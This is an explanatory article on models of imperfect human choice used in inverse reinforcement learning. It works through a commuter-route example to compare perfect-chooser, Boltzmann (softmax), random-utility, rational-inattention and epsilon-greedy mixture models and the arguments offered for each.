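# Models of imperfect human choice: Boltzmann rationality and its alternatives

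## Why inferring goals requires a model of mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a person wants from a record of what they do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible; the inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. Versions of this problem arise in economics, cognitive science and software design. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions deciding which posts to show a user and which jobs a person would find rewarding.

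People make mistakes, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Anyone inferring goals from behaviour has to decide how much of an action reflects a want and how much reflects an error. A choice rule quantifies this with a function that turns the values of the available options into a probability for each. The usual choice rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which an option's probability grows exponentially with its value.

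### Three routes home

Suppose a commuter can drive home by three routes. Route A takes 20 minutes, route B takes 21 and route C takes 30. The commuter cares only about time, and each minute saved compared with the slowest route is worth one point, so the routes have rewards of 10, 9 and 0. A reward is a number for how much a person wants an outcome. An observer who sees only the car has to infer these rewards.

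The drive can count as one choice among three routes or as a series of smaller choices. Suppose a left turn at the first junction leads onto route A, while a right turn leads to a second junction where the road splits into routes B and C. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as the junctions and turns in one drive. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of a person doing a task. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

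The Q-value of an action is the total reward expected after taking it now and making later choices in a specified way. Turning left has a Q-value of 10. Turning right has a Q-value of 9 if the driver goes on to pick B, but only 4.5 if the driver will toss a coin at the second junction. The mistakes a driver is expected to make later can therefore change an action's Q-value.

Real drivers do behave somewhat like this. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked cars in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area by GPS and compared each trip with the fastest available route. About 34% of all trips, but only 13.5% of commutes, followed the fastest route exactly. The chosen route was less than 30 seconds slower than the fastest on about half the trips, and less than five minutes slower on almost 90%. Some of these detours may not be mistakes, since a driver may have dropped off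 a child, stopped for coffee or simply liked the other road. A reward that counts only minutes leaves out such preferences, so choices based on them can look like errors.

### Predicting choices and inferring rewards

When the reward is known, a choice rule predicts behaviour. For example, under a crude rule made up for illustration, a person picks the best option 70% of the time, the second best 25% and the worst 5%, and tied options split their combined probability equally. The commuter would then pick A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%.

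The same rule also runs backwards, from behaviour to reward, by way of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{choices}) = \frac{P(\text{choices} \mid \text{reward}) \; P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{choices})}$$

P(reward) is the prior, meaning how plausible a reward seemed before anyone watched the person. P(choices | reward) is the likelihood, which the choice rule determines. The denominator is the same for every candidate reward, so comparing candidates requires only the likelihood times the prior.

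Suppose the commuter takes route A on four evenings and route B on the fifth. An observer considers three candidate rewards, all equally plausible at first. If the choices are independent given the reward, the likelihood of the true reward under the crude rule is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.060. The table shows this calculation for all three candidates under both the crude rule and one where the commuter always takes the best route and breaks ties at random.

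| Candidate reward (A, B, C) | Likelihood, 70/25/5 rule | Posterior probability | Likelihood, perfect chooser | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves time (10, 9, 0) | 0.0600 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Slightly prefers B (9, 10, 0) | 0.0027 | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| Does not care (0, 0, 0) | 0.0041 | 6% | 0.0041 | 100% |

The two inferences use the same evidence and the same prior and differ only in the choice rule. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes each model of the demonstrator as a different likelihood function, with the rest of the framework unchanged.

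### What goes wrong with a perfect chooser

The right-hand side of the table shows why nobody can safely assume perfect optimality. If the routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 and the commuter never errs, an evening on route B cannot happen. One such evening gives the true reward a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence can repair this, because zero times anything is zero. The commuter could take route A every evening for the next ten years and the observer would still hold that the commuter does not care how long the drive takes. (A candidate on which A and B tie exactly would also survive, but that is wrong too.)

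Weaker assumptions about rationality cause a milder version of the same problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves for Boltzmann rationality that after one suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed level of rationality rises. In the limit of a perfect chooser, it reaches zero. The bound also depends on how much reward the mistake loses, so at the same assumed level, an evening on route C, which loses 10 points, counts far more heavily against the true reward than an evening on B, which loses 1.

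Another, less obvious problem is that perfect choices carry little information about rewards. A perfect chooser takes route A whether the routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, so watching more evenings cannot distinguish these cases. If people make small mistakes more often than large ones, how often they take route B is evidence of how close its reward is to A's. (The crude 70/25/5 rule cannot use this evidence because it depends only on the ranking.) *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that in all three of its simulated test environments, some kinds and amounts of irrationality led to better reward inference than rational behaviour did, provided that the observer had the correct model of the irrationality. That condition is hard to meet, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from it.

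### From optimal to noisy demonstrators

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of determining what reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Their main worry was that too many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A commuter who always takes route A is acting optimally under rewards of (10, 9, 0), (10, 1, 0), or zero for everything. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

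*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) partly avoids the issue. Its algorithm finds a policy that performs about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is enough to copy a skill but not to learn what someone values.

A few years later, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement of an infallible expert. They also replaced the search for a single reward with a probability distribution over rewards, computed by Bayes' rule as in the commuter example. In their model, the expert is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values, and a separate parameter expresses the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They tested this on two kinds of simulated expert with known rewards. One had stopped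 learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases the inferred rewards were closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, even though neither expert followed the assumed choice rule.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed a problem with an earlier method. It required a reward that made the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than any alternative, and often no such reward exists when the demonstrations are imperfect. They instead assigned probabilities to whole trajectories, with probability increasing exponentially with reward. They tested the model on data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. For trips held back from training, the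 model predicted a route from only the start and destination, and on average this route matched 78.8% of the distance driven. Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action rule reached 77.3% and the earlier method 75.3%. Assuming that every driver takes the fastest route gave 72.4%.

These gaps are modest, and the last has two possible causes, because the fastest-route model used a fixed reward and also assumed perfect choices. The study also measures only prediction. Nobody knows what the taxi drivers wanted, so it cannot show that the inferred reward was right.

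Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still describe a single optimal demonstrator as the typical assumption in the field, and they propose a way to relax it without a probabilistic choice rule. The analyst sets an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits. The commuter lost one point in five evenings, an average of 0.2 per drive, so a limit of 0.2 keeps the true reward but a limit of 0.1 excludes it. The method therefore still needs an assumption about mistakes, although a much weaker one than a full set of probabilities. However, it returns a set of rewards, which can include useless ones such as the same reward for everything, so the analyst needs a further criterion to choose among them.

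### Slips, biases and limited computation

So far "mistake" has covered several different things. It helps to separate three sources of error, because they leave different traces in the data.

Random slips don't consistently favor any one option. For example, the commuter might miss the turn for route A while talking to a passenger. Over many evenings these slips average out, and the commuter still takes the best route more often than any other. The 2007 and 2008 models both treat error roughly this way, as noise around good choices.

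A systematic bias shifts choices in the same direction every time. Suppose the commuter wrongly believes that there are roadworks on route A and takes B every evening. An observer who uses the 70/25/5 rule will infer that the commuter prefers B, and more data will strengthen this error. Each evening multiplies the odds of "slightly prefers B" against "saves time" by 2.8, so ten evenings multiply them by about 30,000. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats failures to quit as noise may predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

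Limited computation is the third source of mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry describes a perfectly rational chooser as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", wanted a theory that fits the information and computing power real organisms have. Falling short of perfect rationality can be sensible. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that it would strictly require someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate that digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

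We would expect errors of this kind to grow as the problem gets harder. The driving data partly fit this expectation. Zhu and Levinson found that the share of trips on the fastest route fell to around 5% when start and destination were about 20 miles apart, then rose slightly for very long trips. But short trips also offer fewer alternatives, so the pattern doesn't show that drivers' limited computing power caused the errors.

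Adding noise at the moment of choice does not capture limited computation. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of each option's value before choosing noisily among the options. A commuter who never thought past the first junction has no such estimates. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates evaluation from selection within a single model of how AI language models choose. Discounting of the future and limited planning change which consequences count and by how much, while imprecision, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and random lapses change how the agent selects once it has evaluated the options. The three sources of error overlap in practice, since a person who always plans only one step ahead will keep making the same errors,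 which look like a bias in the data.

### What a choice rule has to do

A choice rule should predict well on choices that weren't used to fit it, as in the taxi study. But there is little reason to infer a reward just to predict choices in familiar situations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that direct imitation works well when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the old ones. Rewards are useful because they still apply when the situation changes. If route A closes, a tally of past evenings contains only one drive on route B and no information about C, but someone who knows that the routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 can predict B. The account of the person's mistakes has to apply in new situations too, and a false belief about roadworks on route A doesn't help predict how the commuter will drive in another city.

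The rule also has to be practical to compute. Ramachandran and Amir need a new set of optimal Q-values for every candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation, so their algorithm moves between neighbouring rewards and reuses most of the previous solution. In the problem Ziebart and colleagues studied, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the length of the trip. They avoided listing every route by working backwards from the end points, and in the taxi study they also compared only reasonably good routes. A psychologically richer rule multiplies the computation required, which is one reason simple rules are still used.

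Finally, the rule should lead to the right reward, which is the hardest requirement to check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation, then trying to work out what the person wants. The table predicts the person perfectly, but the problem remains open. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a helper mimic them. To do better, the helper needs a model of mistakes to specify which parts of the behaviour to leave out, which is why the error model is "the main affair". Behaviour alone cannot settle which error model is correct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as a person who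 is trying to get the opposite of what they want.

Experimenters can partly address the problem by setting the reward themselves. Ghosal and colleagues use a calibration phase in which people pursue a specified reward, so any shortfall can be measured as error. This shows how people err when pursuing a goal they were given, but applying the result to people's own goals requires assuming that they err in the same way.

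## The Boltzmann model and the arguments for it

Boltzmann rationality turns the values of the available options into probabilities by exponentiating them. A person facing options with values v₁, v₂ and so on picks option i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta v_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta v_j)}$$

The sum runs over every available option and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly value affects choice. Computer scientists call the formula softmax and economists call it multinomial logit. The name "Boltzmann" comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula gives the probability that a physical system is in a state with a certain energy, and β is the inverse of temperature.

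For the commuter's routes, worth 10, 9 and 0, the exponentials at β = 1 are about 22,026, 8,103 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00003. Other values of β give very different drivers:

| β | Route A (10) | Route B (9) | Route C (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | practically 0% |

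The odds of one option against another are exp(β × the difference in their values), so at β = 1 each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Adding the same amount to every route's value leaves the odds unchanged. Unlike the crude 70/25/5 rule, the Boltzmann model uses the size of the gaps between values as well as their ranking. At β = 1, four evenings on A and one on B are about 620 times as likely under rewards of (10, 9, 0) as under rewards of (10, 1, 0).

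Choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. Rewards of (10, 9, 0) with β = 1 produce the same behaviour as (20, 18, 0) with β = 0.5, so no amount of choice data can distinguish them. A commuter who cares a lot about time but chooses carelessly can make the same choices as one who cares less but chooses more carefully. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) concludes that claims about the right β are meaningless until someone fixes the reward scale. Analysts therefore have to fix either β or the scale, for example by setting β to 1 or limiting the size of the rewards. The calibration phase that Ghosal and colleagues used, in which people pursue a specified reward, also does this. Pitis includes a proof that, once the scale is fixed, raising β never lowers the agent's average reward, which supports reading β as a measure of rationality.

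### Whole routes and single turns

The formula leaves open what counts as an option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, and puts each trajectory's total reward into the formula. The model can instead treat the person as choosing one action at a time, with Q-values in place of rewards. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes two versions of this. One calculates Q-values assuming that the person will act optimally from then on, and the other assuming that the person will keep making Boltzmann-rational choices.

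At β = 1 all three versions put the commuter on route A 73.1% of the time. They come apart when the driver is sloppier. Recall that a left turn leads to A, and a right turn leads to a second junction where the road splits into B and C. At β = 0.1 the probabilities are:

| Version | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among whole routes | 44.0% | 39.8% | 16.2% |
| Turn by turn, assuming optimal choices later | 52.5% | 33.8% | 13.7% |
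| Turn by turn, assuming Boltzmann choices later | 58.9% | 29.2% | 11.9% |

In the last row the driver allows for the risk of taking C by mistake at the second junction, so the right turn has a Q-value of only 6.4 and the left turn looks better. In the first row the driver turns right more often because two routes lie that way. This effect can be large. If the right turn led to twenty routes worth 9 each, then at β = 1 a driver choosing among whole routes would take A 12% of the time, while a driver choosing turn by turn would take it 73% of the time.

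Ziebart and colleagues modeled taxi drivers as choosing among whole trajectories, while Ramachandran and Amir modeled choices among single actions. Which is better depends on how the person decides. The whole-trajectory model fits someone who compares complete routes on a map before leaving better than someone who decides at each junction. But it assumes that the person considers every possible route, which nobody looking at a map does. Jeon and colleagues note that the observer never sees the set of options, and that a wrong guess about it can damage the inference.

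### Luce's choice axiom

The oldest argument for the formula comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in 1959. IIA is the assumption that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is available. If the commuter takes A 2.7 times as often as B when C is open, the ratio should still be 2.7 when C is closed.

IIA implies that every option has a positive weight, and that its probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights on offer. It does not determine how the weights depend on value. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, the exponential link between them is a further assumption. For example, the weight could be the value itself. The commuter would then take A with probability 10/19 and B with probability 9/19, and closing C would not change the ratio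 between them. But if every route became 10 points better, the probabilities would shift to 41%, 39% and 20%, even though the differences in value between the routes had not changed.

To rule this out, suppose that the odds of one option against another depend only on the difference between their values. Write ψ(d) for the odds in favour of an option that is better by d. The odds of A against B, times the odds of B against C, must equal the odds of A against C. The differences here are 1, 9 and 10, so ψ(1) × ψ(9) = ψ(10), and in general

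$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

This is the multiplicative version of Cauchy's functional equation. It gives ψ(2) = ψ(1)² and ψ(3) = ψ(1)³, and ψ(½) must be the square root of ψ(1). The same reasoning gives ψ(d) = ψ(1)^d for every fraction d. If better options always have better odds, ψ is increasing, so the formula must hold for all other values of d too. Writing ψ(1) as exp(β) gives ψ(d) = exp(βd), the Boltzmann rule.

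How much this derivation establishes about people depends on what "value" means. An analyst who accepts IIA and has no independent measure of value can always define value as the logarithm of the weight, and then the exponential form holds automatically. The form becomes a real claim only when values are also used for something else, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where rewards add up along a trajectory and the analyst wants to apply them to new situations. It then implies that a one-point gap has the same effect on the odds between two good routes as between two terrible ones. That could be true, but the derivation gives no reason to believe it.

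IIA itself is easier to test. Pitis suggests fixing two actions and checking whether their relative odds change when other actions are added or removed. People's choices are known to violate IIA when some options closely resemble each other, an objection the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. When the options are distinct, IIA is a reasonable starting point, and Luce regarded it as a natural benchmark.

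### Noise with a particular shape

Economists usually derive the formula differently, from a random utility model in which the person adds a random disturbance to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices are Boltzmann-rational. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model extremes, such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. With scale 1/β, the probability that a disturbance falls below x is exp(−exp(−βx)).

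The result follows from a change of variable. Multiplying each option's total by −β and exponentiating reverses the order, so the highest total becomes the smallest number. With Gumbel noise, each of these numbers has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens at an average rate of exp(βv). The option with the highest total is therefore the one whose event happens first. The probability that a given event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula.

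In 1977 the psychologist John Yellott proved that, conversely, IIA holds only if the noise is Gumbel, provided that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and that there are at least three options. For this large class of models, Luce's assumption of IIA is therefore equivalent to assuming Gumbel noise.

Matějka and McKay wrote in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that there was no clear economic or psychological justification for assuming that human errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Pitis mentions one possible source of such errors. The Gumbel distribution describes extremes, so someone who repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy estimates may end up with errors that are roughly Gumbel. But nobody has made that argument exact for decisions made over several steps.

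The shape of the noise barely affects how often the model predicts small mistakes, but it greatly affects how often it predicts large ones. *High-Dimensional Linear Preference Model* approximates Gumbel noise by normal noise of the same variance, π²/(6β²). At β = 1, a commuter choosing between A and B takes A 73% of the time with Gumbel noise and 71% with normal noise. Choosing between A and C, the commuter takes C about once in 22,000 evenings with Gumbel noise, which gives the Boltzmann model, and about once in 57 million with normal noise. An observer could hardly distinguish the two models from ordinary evenings, but would draw very different conclusions under each after seeing the commuter take C once.

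A deeper problem affects random utility models in general. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people a screen of red and blue balls and asked them to choose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could find the best action. In one experiment, adding a new action made people more likely to choose an existing one. Random utility models, whatever their noise, and Luce's axiom both rule this out, because under either, adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing an existing one.

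The finding makes sense if people decide how much information to gather. Suppose a commuter takes route A out of habit without checking the traffic. Then a ferry opens that saves a lot of time on some evenings, and the commuter starts checking a traffic app to see whether the ferry is running. The app also shows when route B is faster than A, so the commuter takes B more often than before the ferry opened.

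The noise can also be a passing preference rather than a mistake. If the commuter took route B because they wanted a quieter road that evening, the formula stays the same, but they got what they wanted.

### Good enough on average

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model without assuming a particular distribution of noise. Suppose an observer knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best option. Many choice rules fit that average, so the observer picks the one with the most entropy, because it adds the fewest assumptions. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures uncertainty. It is zero if one option is certain and largest if all options are equally probable.

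The standard way to maximise entropy uses one Lagrange multiplier to hold the average value fixed and another to make the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero makes log p equal to β times the option's value plus a constant, where β is the multiplier on the average value. Exponentiating gives the Boltzmann rule. The further the average value falls below the value of the best option, the smaller β is.

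The commuter who took A four times and B once lost an average of 0.2 points per drive. The Boltzmann rule with the same average loss has β = log 4, or about 1.39, and puts the commuter on A 80% of the time, on B 20% and on C less than once in a million drives. But a commuter who takes A 98% of the time and C 2% also loses an average of 0.2 points, as a good driver who is occasionally distracted and misses the exit might. That pattern has about a fifth of the entropy of the Boltzmann rule's, so it does not satisfy the principle.

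That doesn't make it the less probable pattern among real drivers. Maximum entropy is a sensible default for an observer who knows only an average, but anyone who has watched people drive knows more. If the observer adds that knowledge as further constraints, the result will generally no longer be the Boltzmann rule.

Jeon and colleagues describe this person as a "satisficer", Herbert Simon's term for someone who settles for a good enough option instead of searching for the best, but the match is loose. Simon's satisficer accepts any option above some threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, the commuter would accept A or B but never knowingly C, and an observer with no further information would expect A and B equally often. The derivation instead requires the average reward to reach a certain level, which allows terrible choices as long as good ones make up for them.

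### A price on thinking

The same mathematics can also be read as describing the person rather than the observer. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that one can maximise entropy for a given average value or maximise average value for a given limit on information processing. They regard the first as a principle for estimation and the second as one for deciding with limited resources.

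In their model, a person starts with some probability of choosing each option before thinking about it, p₀, and deliberation changes this to p. Thinking narrows down the possibilities, and they make three assumptions about what this costs:

- The cost depends only on how probable the result was, given the starting point.
- The costs of successive steps add up, so narrowing down to a half and then to half of that costs the same as going straight to a quarter.
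- Less probable results cost more.

The first two give the equation f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), which is Luce's multiplicative equation with a logarithm applied. With the third, the only solution is f(p) = −(1/β) log p. A person who maximises expected value minus this cost solves

$$\max_p \; \sum_i p_i v_i - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_{0,i}}$$

and the answer is that p is proportional to p₀ × exp(βv). If thinking costs nothing, β is infinite and the person always picks the best option. If β is zero, the person just acts on p₀. The plain Boltzmann rule is the special case in which all options start out equally probable.

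Assuming that special case can mislead an observer who infers preferences from choices. Suppose the commuter's habits favour route B, with starting probabilities of 20% for A, 70% for B and 10% for the third route. At β = 1, thinking raises A to 44% and lowers B to 56%. An observer who uses the plain rule will then conclude that the commuter values B about a quarter of a point more than A, when A is actually better by one point.

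*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes the person's thinking more concretely. The person considers an option at random and accepts it with probability exp(β × (its value − the best possible value)), or moves on to another. The commuter accepts A whenever it comes up, B 37% of the time and C almost never. If rejected routes can come up again, the final choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, after an average of 2.2 tries at β = 1. A person could do this without comparing every option, but would still need accurate values for the options considered and a target equal to the value of the best option available.

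One objection is that trading off value against the cost of thinking itself takes thought, and is usually harder than the original problem. Ortega and colleagues accept this, and add that thinking about the cost of that thinking would start an infinite regress. They answer that the person aims for the best option, without calculating the trade-off, and gets interrupted at an unpredictable moment. To an outside observer, the result looks like a compromise between value and effort. They also acknowledge their central assumption, that a single parameter can represent every limit on deliberation. This is a strong assumption for human beings, who may be tired, distracted, rushed or bad at arithmetic.

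Matějka and McKay apply a similar cost to a different activity. In their model the person doesn't know what the options are worth and can investigate before choosing, as a firm does when it interviews job candidates. The person decides how much to find out and about what. Each unit of information costs λ, and the amount of information is the expected fall in entropy. They motivate this by imagining that the person asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, because the fall in entropy is proportional to the number of questions needed. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy leads to

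$$P(i) = \frac{P_0(i)\,\exp(v_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j P_0(j)\,\exp(v_j/\lambda)}$$

where P₀(i) is the probability of choosing option i before learning anything about its actual value. So 1/λ plays the part of β, and cheap information makes for accurate choices. The weights P₀ are part of the person's strategy, and some can be zero, in which case the person ignores those options altogether. This model permits the ferry effect that random utility rules out.

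If all the options look alike beforehand, the weights drop out and leave the plain Boltzmann rule. This might be true for a tourist choosing between three unfamiliar roads, but not for a commuter who has driven all three for years. People who give demonstrations are usually more like the commuter, because they already know the task.

The exponential form also depends on measuring information by entropy. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, replace entropy with a broader family of measures and show that the same kind of argument can then lead to any random utility model with additive noise, including the one with normal noise. People plausibly have limited attention, but that alone doesn't favour the Boltzmann rule over its rivals.

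Experiments can test whether the entropy cost fits. In Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiments, people were more attentive when more money was at stake, and 81% of them showed no significant violation of the general theory that people weigh the value of information against some cost. The entropy cost fit less well, since people typically responded less to higher stakes than it predicts. They also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, although the entropy cost predicts that people will do equally well in all situations with the same payoffs.

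*Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, a study of choices between sooner and later rewards, gives more support to the idea that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. Its model of rational inattention fitted the data best. As the rewards grew, people's choices became less random and the estimated β itself rose. In Dean and Neligh's data, the weak response to incentives amounts to a β that falls as stakes rise. The tasks are too different for the two results to contradict each other, but neither supports using one fixed β for a person across large and small decisions.

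### Chance, choice and the value of a menu

The derivations so far mostly concern a single decision. Pitis extends the axiomatic approach to an agent that acts over many steps, and begins with a conflict. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. If the commuter's choice at β = 1 were a gamble, it would be worth 0.731 × 10 + 0.269 × 9, or 9.73. Many algorithms that use the Boltzmann rule instead give a situation the value

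$$V = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \exp(\beta\, Q(a))$$

which comes to 10.31. Having the three routes to choose from is apparently worth more than driving the best one for certain. The extra 0.58 is exactly the entropy of the choice probabilities divided by β.

Pitis removes the conflict by separating chance from choice. Chance is what the world imposes, such as a traffic jam, and there averaging is correct. At a choice, the agent keeps the ability to adapt, and this can be worth more than a lottery with the same probabilities. Pitis therefore applies the axioms of expected utility only to randomness in the environment, and imposes four conditions on choices:

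- **Policy IIA:** the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values.
- **Value IIA:** the probability of an action depends only on how much the value of the whole menu would fall without it.
- **Policy monotonicity:** better actions have higher probabilities.
- **Value monotonicity:** improving an action never makes the menu worse.

Pitis proves that when there are at least three actions and future rewards are discounted, an agent meets these conditions if and only if, for some β above zero, it follows the Boltzmann rule and values its menus by the formula above. Each action's Q-value is then its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the menus it leads to.

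The proof begins with the derivation from Luce's axiom and then works out the value of a menu. Let f(p) be the drop in a menu's value when an action of probability p is removed. If a menu starts with action 1, adding action 2 and then 3 must give the same value as adding 3 and then 2. The only function that satisfies both this condition and a similar equation for two actions is f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p). For the commuter at β = 1, closing route B lowers the menu's value by 0.31, and closing route A lowers it by 1.31.

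Value IIA is the new assumption, and Pitis acknowledges that it is strong and that much of the result depends on it. Ordinary averaging violates it. If several routes are equally good, closing one leaves the average value unchanged whether there were two routes or twenty, even though the probability of taking that route was a half in the first case and a twentieth in the second.

The theorem requires three actions because with only two, any rule in which the odds rise with the difference in value satisfies policy IIA, including the rule with normal noise. This gap matters because much of the data researchers use to infer rewards consists of comparisons between two options. The theorem also does not determine β, and it assumes that having a choice is valuable.

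Most importantly, Pitis's axioms prescribe how an artificial agent should choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people do choose. A designer may well want an agent whose relative odds of choosing between any two actions stay the same when other actions are added or removed, and can adopt the axioms for that reason. Someone modeling people can't, because the model has to match how they actually choose.

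The commuter example shows why it would be risky to read the theorem as psychology. At β = 0.1, the right turn leads to a choice between routes worth 9 and 0, and this choice is worth 12.4 by Pitis's formula. The left turn leads to a single route worth 10. The agent therefore turns right 56% of the time, as in the whole-route version in the earlier table. It is hard to believe that a careless driver turns right because they value a choice between two worse routes more than one better route, although some people do like to keep their options open.

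### Why people use it anyway

None of these derivations rests on premises that clearly hold for people. The model is still common in psychology, economics and AI, in large part for practical reasons.

Since an exponential is never zero, every action has some probability, and a single mistake can't permanently rule out the true reward as it does with a perfect chooser. The formula is also smooth, so small changes in the rewards cause small changes in the probabilities, and a computer can improve its estimates step by step. Raising the value of an option changes the log-likelihood of one observed choice by β × (1 − P) if the person chose that option and by −β × P if not. Without other constraints, fitting therefore stops when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. For the commuter's five evenings, this makes β times the gap between A and B equal to log 4. (It also pushes the value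 of C, which the commuter never took, down without limit, so the analyst needs a prior to stop it.)

The rule is also flexible. Jeon and colleagues use it to interpret comparisons, corrections and even someone switching a robot off, by treating each as a choice from a set of options. The main computational difficulty is the sum in the denominator, which for demonstrations runs over every possible trajectory. Researchers have several ways to approximate it. Cundy and Filan call the model one of the simplest departures from complete rationality, and note that it has been widely used despite Debreu's objection, for example to explain how people bet.

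Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a more modest defence in December 2020 on AXRP, a podcast hosted by Daniel Filan. Filan had suggested that, given how many strange biases people have, one might use the Boltzmann model because it assumes the least. Shah replied that the model that assumes the least picks actions uniformly at random, and that an observer who used it could never learn anything about the reward. In his view, a useful model has to give every action a decent amount of probability and give better actions more, and the Boltzmann model is a reasonable one that does both.

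Shah thought that learning this way would probably take more data than learning with a correct model of the person's biases, and that the observer would probably mistake systematic errors, such as those of the commuter who imagines roadworks, for preferences.

This is a better argument than most of the formal ones because it assumes so little about people. It also supports models other than the Boltzmann rule, since a random utility model with normal noise meets the same two conditions. It is debatable whether the Boltzmann rule gives every action a decent probability. After four evenings on A and one on B, an observer using β = 1 and the same three candidate rewards as before is 91% confident that the commuter wants to save time. Then the commuter misses a turn and ends up on route C. Under the true reward, this has a probability of 0.00003, while a commuter who doesn't care about time would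 take C a third of the time. That one evening raises the observer's confidence that the commuter doesn't care about time from 5% to 99.8%. Under the crude 70/25/5 rule, the observer would still be 67% confident in the true reward after the same evening.

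## Mixtures of optimal and random choice

The Boltzmann rule makes large blunders so improbable that one missed exit can outweigh many ordinary evenings. One remedy is to assume that the size of a mistake has nothing to do with how often people make it. In the mixture model, a person takes the best option with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε picks uniformly at random from all n options:

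$$P(i) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon + \varepsilon/n & \text{if } i \text{ is the best option} \\ \varepsilon/n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If several options tie for best, they share the 1 − ε probability equally. Economists call the random pick a tremble, and psychologists call it a lapse. In reinforcement learning the rule is called ε-greedy, and learning programs often use it to try actions that currently look inferior. The random pick is sometimes the best option, so the error rate is lower than ε.

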